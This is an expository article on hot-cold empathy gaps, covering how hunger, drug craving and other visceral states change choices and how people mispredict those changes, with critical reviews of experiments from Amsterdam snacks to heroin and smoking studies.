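# Hot-cold empathy gaps and preferences that depend on hunger, craving, arousal and fear

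## Hot and cold states, and the two claims made about them

A hot-cold empathy gap occurs when a person in one bodily or emotional state misjudges what they or someone else would want or do in another. For example, people who have just eaten misjudge how they will choose when hungry, and people with a craving misjudge how they will choose once it has passed. Economists and psychologists have studied these mistakes since the 1990s, mostly in cases of hunger, drug craving, sexual arousal, pain and fear.

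Someone who skips lunch and goes to the supermarket at six buys more food than they would have after dinner, and some of it looks like a mistake the next day. Experiments partly support this. Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, a lecture course at MIT, describes studies in which researchers gave a candy bar to a random sample of people entering a supermarket, or varied the time since shoppers' last meal. Hungrier shoppers tended to buy more food, and more junk food. However, a well-known 2013 article on hungry grocery shoppers is among six that the JAMA Network journals retracted because their results could not be verified, as AP reported in *Food research articles retracted by leading medical journal* (2018). *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* describes the wider literature on hunger and consumer choice as mixed, with some studies finding negligible effects or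 none.

### Visceral factors

The basic vocabulary comes from George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Out of Control* (1996), he used the term "visceral factors" for states including hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain, and craving for a drug. Visceral factors are defined first by feeling good or bad in themselves, usually bad. For example, being hungry is worse than not being hungry, even if one eats exactly the same things either way. Second, they change how much a person wants particular goods and actions. Hunger makes people want food more, anger makes them want to hit back, and pain makes them want painkillers.

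In a hot state, a given visceral factor is strong, and in a cold state it is weak or absent. The terms are relative to the factor, so someone who is hungry but not afraid is in a hot state for hunger and a cold state for fear. Hot and cold are the ends of a continuum, which Loewenstein illustrates with sleepiness. A slightly sleepy person quite reasonably leaves work early. Someone who knows how painful getting up will be puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room. At the extreme, drivers fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

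A recent experiment supports the word "particular" in the second mark. March, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, tested 70 people on two mornings, both after an overnight fast. On one morning, participants first received a protein shake with a quarter of a day's calories. At each session they made 190 choices between tastier and healthier foods, 190 between a small book coupon soon and a larger one later, and 190 between more money for themselves and more for a charity. Hunger shifted food choices towards the tastier option but did not make people more impatient about coupons or more selfish about money. The coupon result fits Loewenstein's guess that a hungry person would trade off present and future money much as anyone else does. The charity result goes against his expectation that intense visceral factors make people selfish, although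 missing breakfast is a fairly weak test of intense hunger.

### A change in choice, and a mistake about the change

Two claims in this literature are easy to confuse. The first, the state effect, is that the state a person is in when they choose changes what they choose. The second, the hot-cold empathy gap, is that people misjudge that change when they forecast their own choices or somebody else's.

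A state effect can occur without a gap. A shopper who knows how hunger affects what she buys might eat an apple before she sets out. Her tastes change with her hunger, but she has made no error about them. The classic case is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, point out that Ulysses had no empathy gap. He knew that his preferences would change, and he wanted to act on his present ones. This is an example of commitment, which means giving up an option, or paying someone to remove it, so as not to choose it later.

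In the opposite case, a person expects a state to change his behavior and it does not. Suppose a man believes that missing breakfast makes him mean, so he puts off all decisions about charity until the afternoon. If the coupon-and-charity results above hold for him, he is wrong, because hunger does not change his generosity. March and colleagues had also registered the prediction that hunger would make people more impatient and more selfish.

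In most of the errors that researchers report, by contrast, people's tastes do change, and by more than they expected. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) reviewed the evidence in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* and concluded that people generally know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. The one possible exception they knew of was noise, which people expect to get used to but tend to find more irritating over time.

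The two claims have different practical consequences. A person subject only to the state effect can plan around it, but a person who also has the gap may not see the need to. In Loewenstein's example, a late sleeper underestimates how reluctant they will be to get up the next morning and leaves the alarm clock within reach.

The two claims also require different evidence. A hungry shopper's full basket may include extra food to eat in the car, and buying food to eat now involves no forecast. Only the extra food bought for later in the week, as though the shopper would still be this hungry on Thursday, counts as a mistake. Schilbach therefore treats the supermarket studies as imperfect evidence of misprediction.

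### Which way the error runs, and whom it is about

A cold-to-hot gap is an error that someone in a cold state makes about a hot one. Read and van Leeuwen give the example of people who announce after a huge dinner that they will skip breakfast, then eat the same breakfast as always the next morning. A hot-to-cold gap is the reverse error, as when a very hungry person orders more than they can eat. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, note that there are fewer demonstrations of hot-to-cold gaps. They suspect this is because researchers have cared more about addiction and behaviour in the heat of the moment, which are mostly cold-to-hot problems. Read and van Leeuwen's explanation is that people spend little of their lives in hot states and seldom make plans while in them.

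Most experiments study people's predictions about their future selves, but people can make the same error about the past. In one of Schilbach's examples, people are more likely to return to a restaurant if they were hungry when they first tried it, because they credit the food for enjoyment that came from their hunger. Loewenstein cites a researcher who had interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror. Interrogators had made some of them betray friends or family by keeping them awake or forcing them to stand for hours. These people may have found the memory especially hard to live with because, years later, they could no longer understand why such seemingly mild methods had broken them.

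The judgment can also be about another person. Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment at a campus gym in which people read about three hikers lost without food or water, just before or just after at least 20 minutes of hard exercise. Before exercising, 57% thought thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. After exercising, 88% did. When asked how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place, 61% expected thirst to trouble them more before exercising, and 92% did after. Tiredness seems to have a similar effect. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) cites a study by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch in which workers believed others were less willing to work when they themselves were more tired.

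The two groups at the gym judged the same hikers' predicament differently, so they cannot both have been right. But the comparison does not show which group was wrong, or by how much.

### The two-by-two design

To measure the size of the error, an experiment has to vary two things separately: the state a person is in when choosing, and the state they will be in when they consume what they chose. Read and van Leeuwen did this with snacks. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to pick a snack for delivery in a week's time, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and they put the question at one or the other of those same times of day. These are the shares who picked an unhealthy snack (chocolate, crisps or nuts) over a piece of fruit:

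| | Will be hungry when eating | Will be full when eating |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry when choosing** | 78% | 42% |
| **Full when choosing** | 56% | 26% |

In two of the cells, hungry people choose for a hungry moment and full people choose for a full one, so nobody has to imagine a different state. The difference between those cells, 78% against 26%, puts the state effect at 52 percentage points. This assumes, as Loewenstein and colleagues spell out, that these choices reflect what people truly want in each state.

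Within each column, the future state is fixed and the present one varies. The left-hand column shows the cold-to-hot gap: everyone will be hungry when the snack arrives, but people who are full now choose the unhealthy snack 22 points less often than people who are hungry now. The right-hand column shows the hot-to-cold gap, since everyone will be full, but those who are hungry now choose the unhealthy snack 16 points more often.

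The difference along each row shows how much people allow for the change in their hunger. Full people who expect to be hungry move 30 of the 52 points they should, and hungry people who expect to be full move 36. Read and van Leeuwen call these row differences the empathy gaps when they compare sizes, which is confusing because a person with no foresight would score zero on them. Their conclusion that the two gaps are about equal still holds when the gaps are measured down the columns instead. The two column differences, like the two row differences, are 6 points apart, and the paper's statistical test found no reliable difference.

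Many studies fill in only part of this table. They often compare a hot group and a cold group who both look ahead to the same hot state, which covers only the left-hand column. This is enough to show that a gap exists, but not how large it is relative to the state effect.

A week later, the researchers brought the snacks and let everyone choose again on the spot. In all four groups, more people took the unhealthy snack than had planned to. This shift can't all be counted as misprediction, because people who were hungry on both occasions changed their minds too, even though they could tell from their own appetite what they would want. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the shift to the extra pull of anything available immediately, and they distinguish it from the empathy gap.

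### Writing it down: u(c,s)

A utility function assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Economists often write it as u(c), where c is whatever the person consumes. If a person's tastes depend on their state, c alone does not determine the number. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore write state-dependent utility as u(c,s), the value of consuming c when the person's state is s. In their usage, consumption includes owning a mug or living with noise, and a state can be a level of hunger, a mood or a degree of addiction.

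Schilbach has a worked example with burgers and money:

- u(c, hungry) = 5 × (number of burgers) + dollars
- u(c, full) = 1 × (number of burgers) + dollars

This person will pay up to $5 for a burger when hungry and up to $1 when full. If a burger costs $3, she buys it when hungry but not when full. This is a preference reversal across states, because her choice changes even though the options are the same. The function also stays the same, and only its input s changes.

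The empathy gap can be expressed in the same notation. If she is asked after lunch what a burger will be worth to her this evening, when she will be hungry, the correct answer is $5. If she says $2, she has made a cold-to-hot error of $3. Her answer lies between her present valuation and her true future one, and mixing the two in this way is called projection bias.

None of this settles what happens inside the person. Hunger might be one input to a single valuation, as the notation u(c,s) suggests, or it might strengthen a drive, a separate process that pushes the person towards food. Loewenstein accepted that one could formally treat visceral factors as inputs into tastes, but he thought this would obscure several important differences between visceral factors and tastes.

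### The seven propositions of 1996

*Out of Control* also set out seven claims for later experiments to test, which Loewenstein called propositions to stress that they were tentative. (1) The stronger a visceral factor is now, the further people's behaviour departs from what they think desirable. (2) Future visceral factors hardly distort people's plans in this way. (3) Raising a factor equally now and later still tilts people towards consuming now. (4) Present factors mildly influence decisions about a future in which they will be gone. (5) People underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their behaviour, and (6) they forget how strongly those factors affected it in the past. (7) The same patterns apply to other people, who take roughly the place of our future and past selves.

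He was right to, because the support was uneven. For the first he had mainly illustrations, such as panic and the sleeping driver. For the second he cited a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski in which most expectant mothers said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, and most reversed the decision once labour pains began. The reversal shows that pain changes the choice, but does not by itself show that the women had misjudged the pain. The third drew on Walter Mischel's experiments with children, who found it harder to wait for a better treat when either treat was in front of them and easier when they saw only a photograph. The evidence for the fifth was experimental but did not involve hunger or craving. People failed to predict how attached they would become to an object once they owned it, and people who knew that most subjects in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had delivered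 what they believed were powerful shocks still thought they themselves would have refused. For the sixth, studies of whether women accurately remember the pain of childbirth were about evenly split. The seventh rested mostly on anecdotes, including one about a fight over oxygen masks on a transatlantic flight.

The remaining one is the fourth, for which the hungry grocery shoppers were the main evidence. Loewenstein expected its effect to be minor compared with the other six. In the Amsterdam table, it is the 16 points in the right-hand column, nearly a third of the whole state effect.

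## Hunger: choosing food now, and choosing it for later

Inexperience can't be the whole explanation for errors in forecasting hunger, since adults have had decades of practice with it, several times a day at roughly known hours. Read and van Leeuwen chose office snacks for this reason. Earlier experiments on empathy gaps had used situations that people had probably never thought about, such as curiosity about the answers to a quiz. Read and van Leeuwen wanted the most mundane case they could find, and they still found errors of 22 and 16 percentage points.

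### What people took when the snacks arrived

The researchers approached staff at banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and several shops in Amsterdam. They told people only that they were giving away free snacks and would be back in a week. The options were apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers, paprika crisps and coated nuts. A week later, the researchers asked each person which snack they wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier choice. Many people felt they should stick to their first choice. The researchers told them they could have anything, and showed anyone who doubted this a list containing only people's names.

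The last column below shows how far people departed from their plans. It follows from the paper's counts of how many people switched:

| Hunger when planning | Hunger when the snack arrived | Planned an unhealthy snack | Took one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

Nearly all the switching was from fruit to other snacks. In each group, between 62% and 82% of the people who had planned on fruit took something else, while at most 8% of those who had planned on chocolate, crisps or nuts changed to fruit.

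The choices of people who planned while hungry and got their snack just after lunch are the clearest sign that more than an empathy gap was involved. If their only mistake had been to project their hunger forward, some of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack should have switched to fruit once they were full. None of the 22 did, and 19 of the 28 who had planned on fruit switched to an unhealthy snack.

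Read and van Leeuwen use a standard model of impatience to describe the pull of immediately available food. People count whatever happens now at its full value, and multiply everything later by a factor, beta, that is less than 1. Suppose that fruit gives 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 afterwards, that chocolate gives 100 and 100, and that beta is 0.5:

- **Choosing on the spot:** fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125, and chocolate is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.
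- **Choosing in advance:** fruit is worth 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5, and chocolate is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

This person wants fruit for next week but chocolate for today, although she is equally hungry on both days. She may correctly predict that she will want the chocolate next week, and may hope to make herself behave better then than she is willing to behave now. Read and van Leeuwen compare her to smokers who promise to give up after one last cigarette.

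The second round of choices raises a question about the size of the empathy gap, because it suggests that people had overestimated the effect of hunger when they planned. The state effect of 52 points came from choices made a week ahead. On the spot, 90% of hungry people and 76% of full people took an unhealthy snack, a difference of only 14 points. When planning, people had allowed for a difference of 33 points between being hungry and being full at the time of the snack (67% against 34%, averaged over how hungry they were when they planned).

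There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, nine people in ten took the unhealthy snack, so hunger could not raise that share much further. Second, the earlier plans seem to have influenced the later choices, since people who had planned while full ate slightly more fruit than people who had planned while hungry. (Read and van Leeuwen therefore advise planning to have the salad, even though you will probably order the hamburger anyway.) Even so, any estimate of projection bias from these data must treat the plans as people's true tastes, and the behaviour a week later only partly supports that assumption.

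A simpler weakness is that nobody measured hunger. Time of day served as a proxy for it, and late afternoon differs from early afternoon in other ways. People may be more tired at five o'clock, or may associate crisps with that time of day.

### Putting a price on the error

The share of people who choose chocolate is also an indirect measure of how far anyone misjudged its value. Fisher and Rangel (2014), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, measured the error in money. Hungry and full participants bid for foods in a laboratory, knowing they would eat some of the items when hungry and others when full. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for a snack they would eat when hungry.

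The two gaps were equal, although Read and van Leeuwen had given reasons to expect either one to be larger. A full person has to imagine a feeling that is absent and, for many visceral factors, fairly rare. Not being hungry is an ordinary condition, so a hungry person has less to imagine, but may be too absorbed in the present to try. If one difficulty were much greater than the other, the bids should have shown unequal gaps. The equal gaps also fit the Amsterdam result.

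According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*, Fisher and Rangel also concluded that public policy should take the two gaps equally seriously, because they lead to mistakes of similar size. That is reasonable for snacks, but it does not necessarily apply to states where a mistake in one direction does far more harm than a mistake in the other.

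The errors in valuation came from how tasty people expected the food to be and how much weight they gave to taste. Judgments of healthiness did not appear to contribute. On this evidence, a hungry shopper would benefit more from picturing how the food will taste after dinner than from a reminder about her health.

A Spanish experiment repeated the design with different food and a better check on hunger. De-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, recruited 98 people who did the food shopping for their households. All the sessions began at one o'clock, before lunch. Participants bid for four sheep's-milk cheeses in three rounds, ate tortilla, squid and other tapas until they were full, and then bid in three more rounds. Half knew that the researchers would deliver any cheese they won before lunch the next day, and half knew that it would come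 after lunch. These were the average bids, in euros per 100 grams:

| | Delivery before lunch | Delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry when bidding** | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| **Full when bidding** | 1.22 | 1.00 |

The cold-to-hot gap is 7 cents and the hot-to-cold gap is 15 cents, out of a state effect of 29 cents. The difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant.

Everybody bid hungry first and full second, so the effect of eating is mixed with the effect of practice. Bids had already dropped with practice by about 7 cents between the first round and the second, before anyone had eaten. Comparing only the last hungry round with the first full one reduces this problem and shrinks the gaps to roughly 5 and 10 cents. Semi-cured cheese also keeps well, so a person who received it after lunch could save it for the next time they were hungry. The experiment supports a hot-to-cold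 gap in food valuation, but its estimates of the gap's size are not very reliable.

### Shoppers with and without a list

The best-known supermarket experiment on this error is *The Future Is Now* (2002), by Daniel Gilbert, Michael Gill and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers what they intended to buy, and gave some of them a muffin before they entered the store. According to *Predictably Misbehaving*, a set of course slides, the figure for unplanned food purchases was 51% without a muffin and 34% with one.

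The extra purchases may again have been food for that day, but another result gives some evidence against this. As de-Magistris and Gracia describe it, hunger raised the share of spending that went on unplanned food among shoppers who had no list with them, but made no difference among those who had one. Someone who wants a sandwich for the walk home can buy it with or without a list, whereas a list should help much more if hunger makes people lose track of what they will want later in the week. The result isn't conclusive, since a list might also make people feel bound to follow it.

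Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that the same research also shows the opposite error, in which shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. They treat this as something of an exception. In most of the research on emotional forecasts that they review, people overestimate how strongly they will react to future events, and underestimates occur mainly when someone in a cold state has to imagine a hot one.

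A 2013 article by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported that hungry grocery shoppers bought more high-calorie food, but it has been retracted and should not count as evidence on either side. Other researchers had found much earlier that hungry shoppers buy more, and March and colleagues cite a supermarket study from 1969. Even if the retracted article had been sound, it would have been evidence mainly for the state effect.

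### Money, delay and risk

A hungry person will pay more for a sandwich. It is much less clear whether she also becomes more impatient about her savings or more willing to gamble. If she does, hunger changes her preferences more generally, not only how much she values food.

Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people in Dundee twice, once after a ten-hour fast and once within two hours of a meal. At each session, participants chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one after a delay of between an hour and a year. The rewards were chocolate bars, money or song downloads. Hunger might make people impatient for money because money buys food, so the study also included songs, which do nothing to relieve hunger.

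The researchers fitted each person's choices with the formula V = R / (1 + kD), where V is the present value of a reward R that arrives after D days. The discount rate k is higher for more impatient people. The value of a reward falls by half after 1/k days, so this half-life is a convenient measure of patience. Hunger shortened the median half-life for all three rewards:

| Reward | Half-life when fed | Half-life when hungry | Effect size (d) |
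|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bars | 35 days | 3 days | 1.30 |
| Money | 90 days | 40 days | 0.63 |
| Song downloads | 40 days | 12 days | 0.62 |

The effect size d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and 1.30 is very large. On a logarithmic scale, the average effect on money and songs was about a quarter of the effect on chocolate.

The chocolate result may not involve patience. In the u(c,s) notation, a chocolate bar now is worth more to a hungry person because she is hungry now, while the value of a bar next month depends on how hungry she is then. She could therefore accept fewer bars today even if she is as patient as usual. (If she projected her present hunger entirely onto next month, the later bars would look more attractive too, and the effect would mostly vanish.) This explanation doesn't work for songs, where the main reason for caution is that nobody received any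 of the rewards.

Five years earlier, de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014) had found nearly the opposite in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*. They asked 46 students to fast overnight and gave half of them breakfast before testing. The hungry students were more patient about large sums of money, but the groups did not differ on small or medium ones. Their median discount rates for large sums convert to half-lives of about 100 days for the fed group and 250 days for the hungry group. Fed participants in Utrecht and Dundee were therefore about equally patient, but hunger seems to have made people more patient in Utrecht and less patient in Dundee.

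Skrynka and Vincent suspect that the difference comes from comparing two groups instead of testing the same people twice. This is plausible, because people differ a lot in patience, and with about 23 students in each group, a few unusually patient ones could shift the median. An effect that appears for only one of three reward sizes is also more likely to arise by chance.

The "gamble" in the title refers to two other experiments by de Ridder and colleagues, with 30 and 50 students. Participants drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid €100 a card but, after penalties, lost €250 over every ten cards. The other two paid €50 a card and gained €250 over every ten. Of the last 60 cards, hungry students took an average of 33.4 from the profitable decks, and fed students took 25.9. In the second experiment, the researchers raised appetite by asking half the participants how much they wanted each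 of ten snacks, while the others rated the snacks' prices. Those asked about their appetite took an average of 28.9 cards from the profitable decks, and those who rated prices took 22.1.

De Ridder and colleagues interpret this as evidence that hungry people rely more on gut feelings, and that gut feelings help when a problem is too complicated to work out. But two of the four decks were good, so someone drawing at random would pick a good one 30 times on average. The hungry students barely beat that, and the students with a primed appetite fell just short of it. The comparison groups did worse than chance, and that is the result that needs explaining. In a separate task, the original 46 students earned money by inflating a balloon and lost it if the balloon burst. Hunger had no detectable effect on their risk-taking.

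The 2026 experiment by March and colleagues is better designed than either of these, with real rewards and an analysis plan registered in advance. It found no reliable effect of hunger on patience about book coupons or on generosity.

| | People | Rewards | Effect of hunger on patience about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skrynka and Vincent | 50, each tested twice | Hypothetical | Less patient |
| De Ridder and colleagues | 46, in two groups | Hypothetical | More patient about large sums only |
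| March and colleagues | 70, each tested twice | Real book coupons | No reliable change |

However, the contrast between food and coupons is less sharp than March and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Hunger changed food and coupon choices by almost the same amount (0.198 and 0.188 on the log-odds scale). The food effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the coupon effect was not significant (p = 0.19) because its estimate was less precise. In a model they fitted to people's choices and response times, hungry participants also began each coupon choice with a weaker leaning towards the later, larger reward.

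Some of their other evidence does separate food from the other tasks. Hungry participants looked longer at the tastier food, and the health label seemed to influence them only while they were looking at it. Nothing similar happened with coupons or donations. The contrast between food and the other tasks also became clearer when the researchers used the change in each person's hunger rating as a predictor. They suggest that a protein shake may be too weak a contrast with fasting, and that a carbohydrate meal might have produced effects in the non-food tasks.

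Hunger probably makes people slightly more impatient about money, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence that it changes food choices. *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010) tested people's choices among snacks that differed in taste, portion size and delay. According to March and colleagues' summary, hunger made people care more about getting food immediately and getting a large portion.

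Research on blood sugar points to a similar division between food and everything else. Orquin and Kurzban pooled earlier studies in *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (2016) and found that low glucose made people decide more intuitively, but only when the decision had nothing to do with food. This gives some support to de Ridder and colleagues' idea that hungry people rely on intuition in a card game, though not to the claim that they play better. It is harder to reconcile with the null results for coupons and donations, although low glucose is not the same as feeling hungry, and intuitive choices need not be impatient. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, concluded from the meta-analysis that eating chocolate before a tense marital discussion would do little good, because the main effect of low glucose is to make people think about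 finding food.

A once-popular explanation for why hungry people are impatient was that self-control uses up glucose. *The Bitter Truth About Sugar and Willpower* examined the pattern of published results behind that idea and found that selective publication or reporting may have influenced them.

Participants in fasting experiments know whether they have eaten, so their expectations may also affect their choices. *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* (2024) tested the effect of expectations with a placebo. The 88 women who were told it would reduce their hunger wanted snacks less than the 83 women in a control group (d = 0.44). Women who were told it would increase their hunger did not differ from the control group. Part of a meal's effect on food choice may therefore come from the belief that one has eaten enough.

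### The hungry judges

The most famous claim about hunger and decisions unrelated to food comes from a study of parole rulings. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed about 1,100 rulings by Israeli judges in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of each session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the judges took a food break.

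This is evidence about hunger only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected the same year, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, tended to come last. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

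Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly weak cases at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a good part of the drop even if the judge decides cases the same way throughout.

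Even if the drop is real, it does not show that hunger is the cause, because a break gives judges rest as well as food. The effect is also suspiciously large. If hunger explained all of it, hunger would affect judges' views of prisoners more than it affected Amsterdam office workers' choices between a Mars bar and an apple.

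## Drug craving: what a dose or a cigarette is worth

Fisher and Rangel's bidders misjudged the value of a snack by about 20 cents. The comparable difference was $25 when researchers asked people dependent on heroin to value an extra dose of their medication.

### An extra dose before and after the regular one

The medication was buprenorphine, an opioid that clinics give to heroin users to prevent withdrawal. Patients can take several days' supply at once, and a clinic in Vermont used this to control withdrawal in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* (Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, 2002). A patient took five daily doses in one visit, which prevented withdrawal for about four days, then returned on the fifth day with mild symptoms and took the next dose. The researchers asked questions either before this dose or after it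 had taken effect, so they could study the same person in a hot state and a cold state.

Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and others used the same approach in *Altered States* (2007), whose main results come from Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. For eight weeks they studied 13 people who were staying off heroin. The participants chose between various sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine, on top of the one they would get anyway. Sometimes the extra dose was available immediately. At other times it would come five days later, when the next regular dose would be overdue and craving would be back. The choices were real, and these were the median values of the extra dose:

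- **Craving now, extra dose now:** $75
- **Craving now, extra dose in five days:** $60
- **Satisfied now, extra dose in five days:** $35

Patients who were craving valued an extra dose at a later time, when they would be craving again, at $60, while satisfied patients valued the same dose at $35. Only the patients' present state differs, as in the left-hand column of the Amsterdam snack table, so the cold-to-hot gap is $25. The satisfied patients seem to have been the ones who were wrong, because patients who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at $75. The drop from $75 to $60 may only reflect the usual preference for getting things sooner.

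However, a patient who has just taken his dose might accurately foresee next week's craving and still choose the money, because he would rather not take extra opioids. Read and van Leeuwen raised a similar possibility about people who planned to eat fruit, and it is more plausible for someone in treatment for heroin addiction than for an office worker considering a Mars bar. The $25 may therefore reflect both a misjudgment of future craving and a wish to resist it.

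### Patience in withdrawal

Giordano and Bickel's team, which also included Badger and Loewenstein, had used the dosing schedule to study patience. They too had 13 patients and eight weeks of sessions, so these were probably the same people, and the two results should not count as independent evidence. At each of eight sessions, four in withdrawal and four after a dose, the patients chose between a smaller amount of money or heroin now and a larger amount after a delay of between a week and 25 years. The researchers fitted the same formula as Skrynka and Vincent used for hunger, so the results convert to half-lives in the same way:

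| Reward | Half-life after a dose | Half-life in withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 62 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Heroin worth $1,000 | 21 weeks | 12 weeks |

Withdrawal cut both half-lives by nearly half. In the Dundee hunger experiment, by contrast, fasting had a far larger effect on chocolate than on money. Withdrawal seems to make people more impatient in general, not only about heroin.

One objection is that money can buy heroin, so a patient in withdrawal might want $1,000 now for the same reason that he wants the drug now. Giordano and colleagues reply that money and heroin should then lose value with delay at the same rate, whereas heroin lost value two to three times faster. But they accept that money could be a partial substitute for heroin, which would explain some of the effect. The study had no equivalent of the song downloads in Dundee.

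All these rewards were hypothetical. Giordano and colleagues cite research in which people were equally patient about real and hypothetical rewards, but the comparisons they describe involved money. A hypothetical question might also produce its own empathy gap. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* argues that people who only imagine having to eat unpleasant food underestimate how much they would pay to avoid it.

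The researchers also gave patients unusual instructions, asking them to choose as they would have done before treatment, or while they were actively using opioids. Patients in both conditions were therefore imagining a situation other than their current one, yet their answers still depended on whether they had taken their medication that day. The instructions make the study a weaker measure of how withdrawal affects real financial decisions. But the results are also some evidence of an empathy gap, since how patients chose in the past cannot depend on whether they have had today's dose.

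Another 13 people enrolled but dropped out or failed to stay off opioids. They resembled the others in age, years of dependence and previous heroin use, and Giordano and colleagues conclude that their choices would probably have been similar. This is doubtful, because people who cannot get through the first weeks without heroin may well have stronger cravings than people who can. The results may therefore understate the effect of withdrawal on heroin users generally.

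### Five minutes without a cigarette

Michael Sayette of the University of Pittsburgh, with Loewenstein and others, avoided some of these problems by studying smokers who had no interest in quitting. Such people have less reason to give a low price out of a wish to reform. The 98 participants in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008) each smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, and the researchers assigned them to three groups:

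- **The hot group** went without smoking for 12 hours before the first session, which the researchers checked with a breath test. At the session, they held a lit cigarette without smoking it.
- **The cold group** smoked right up to the start of the first session, and held a roll of tape instead of a cigarette.
- **The comparison group** came only to the second session.

At the first session, smokers in the hot and cold groups named the smallest payment they would accept to delay smoking by five minutes at the second session. They knew that by then they would have gone 12 hours without smoking and would be holding a lit cigarette. At the second session, when everyone was craving a cigarette, they could revise the amount.

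According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trouble Quitting?*, nearly half of the cold group, who had been satisfied when they made their forecast, now wanted more money than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of the hot group. The cold group's average price rose significantly, while the hot group's fell slightly (Yong, 2008, *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*).

The hot group's result also helps to rule out another explanation, that people want something more when it is immediately available, as Read and van Leeuwen found in Amsterdam. If holding a cigarette had that effect here, the hot group should have raised its price too.

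But besides being in the right state, the hot group had just practised the exact situation they were forecasting. The cold group had only held a roll of tape, and even a heavy smoker has probably never held a lit cigarette without smoking it. Some of the cold group's error may therefore come from unfamiliarity with an odd task. The researchers could have tested this by having smokers go through the hot session one day and make their forecasts on another, after smoking.

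The three groups were also fairly small. If they were about the same size, the difference between nearly half and a quarter is seven or eight people.

Sayette gives the example of a smoker who has just had a cigarette and agrees to go to a party where many people will be smoking. Loewenstein argues that if smokers cannot appreciate their own future cravings, people who have never smoked are even less likely to. This is plausible, but the experiment included no non-smokers. There is less evidence on smokers' hot-to-cold errors, although *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* (2022) mentions a finding that smokers who are craving overestimate how much they will want cigarettes in the future.

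### Adding to a price or multiplying it

The studies so far show that people put a higher price on a drug when they crave it, but not how craving changes the price. In *The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value*, Konova, Louie and Glimcher (2018) compared three possibilities: craving might add a fixed amount to the value of the thing craved, multiply its value, or change how quickly people lose interest in getting more of it.

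These possibilities are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose that a smoker who is not craving would pay $2 for one cigarette, $4 for four and $6 for nine. The invented prices below show what each kind of change would do:

| | 1 cigarette | 4 cigarettes | 9 cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No craving** | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| **Craving adds $1** | $3.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| **Craving multiplies value by 1.5** | $3.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
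| **Interest falls off more slowly** | $2.00 | $5.28 | $9.31 |

An experimenter who sold only single cigarettes could not tell whether craving adds a fixed amount to the price or multiplies it, because the price is $3 either way. With nine cigarettes, the price is $7 if craving adds and $9 if it multiplies. The two differ because a multiplier, unlike a fixed amount, raises the price by more when more cigarettes are on offer.

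Konova and colleagues modeled people's bids as ω × quantity^α. The weight ω sets the overall level of the bids, and the exponent α sets how quickly the value of additional units falls off. When α is below 1, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. In the example, ω is 2 and α is 0.5 without craving. Multiplying by 1.5 raises ω to 3. In the bottom row, ω stays at 2 and α rises to 0.7.

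If craving multiplies the value a person places on something, it would be acting on the valuation itself. If it adds a fixed bonus, that bonus could come from a separate signal that doesn't depend on how much the person values the thing.

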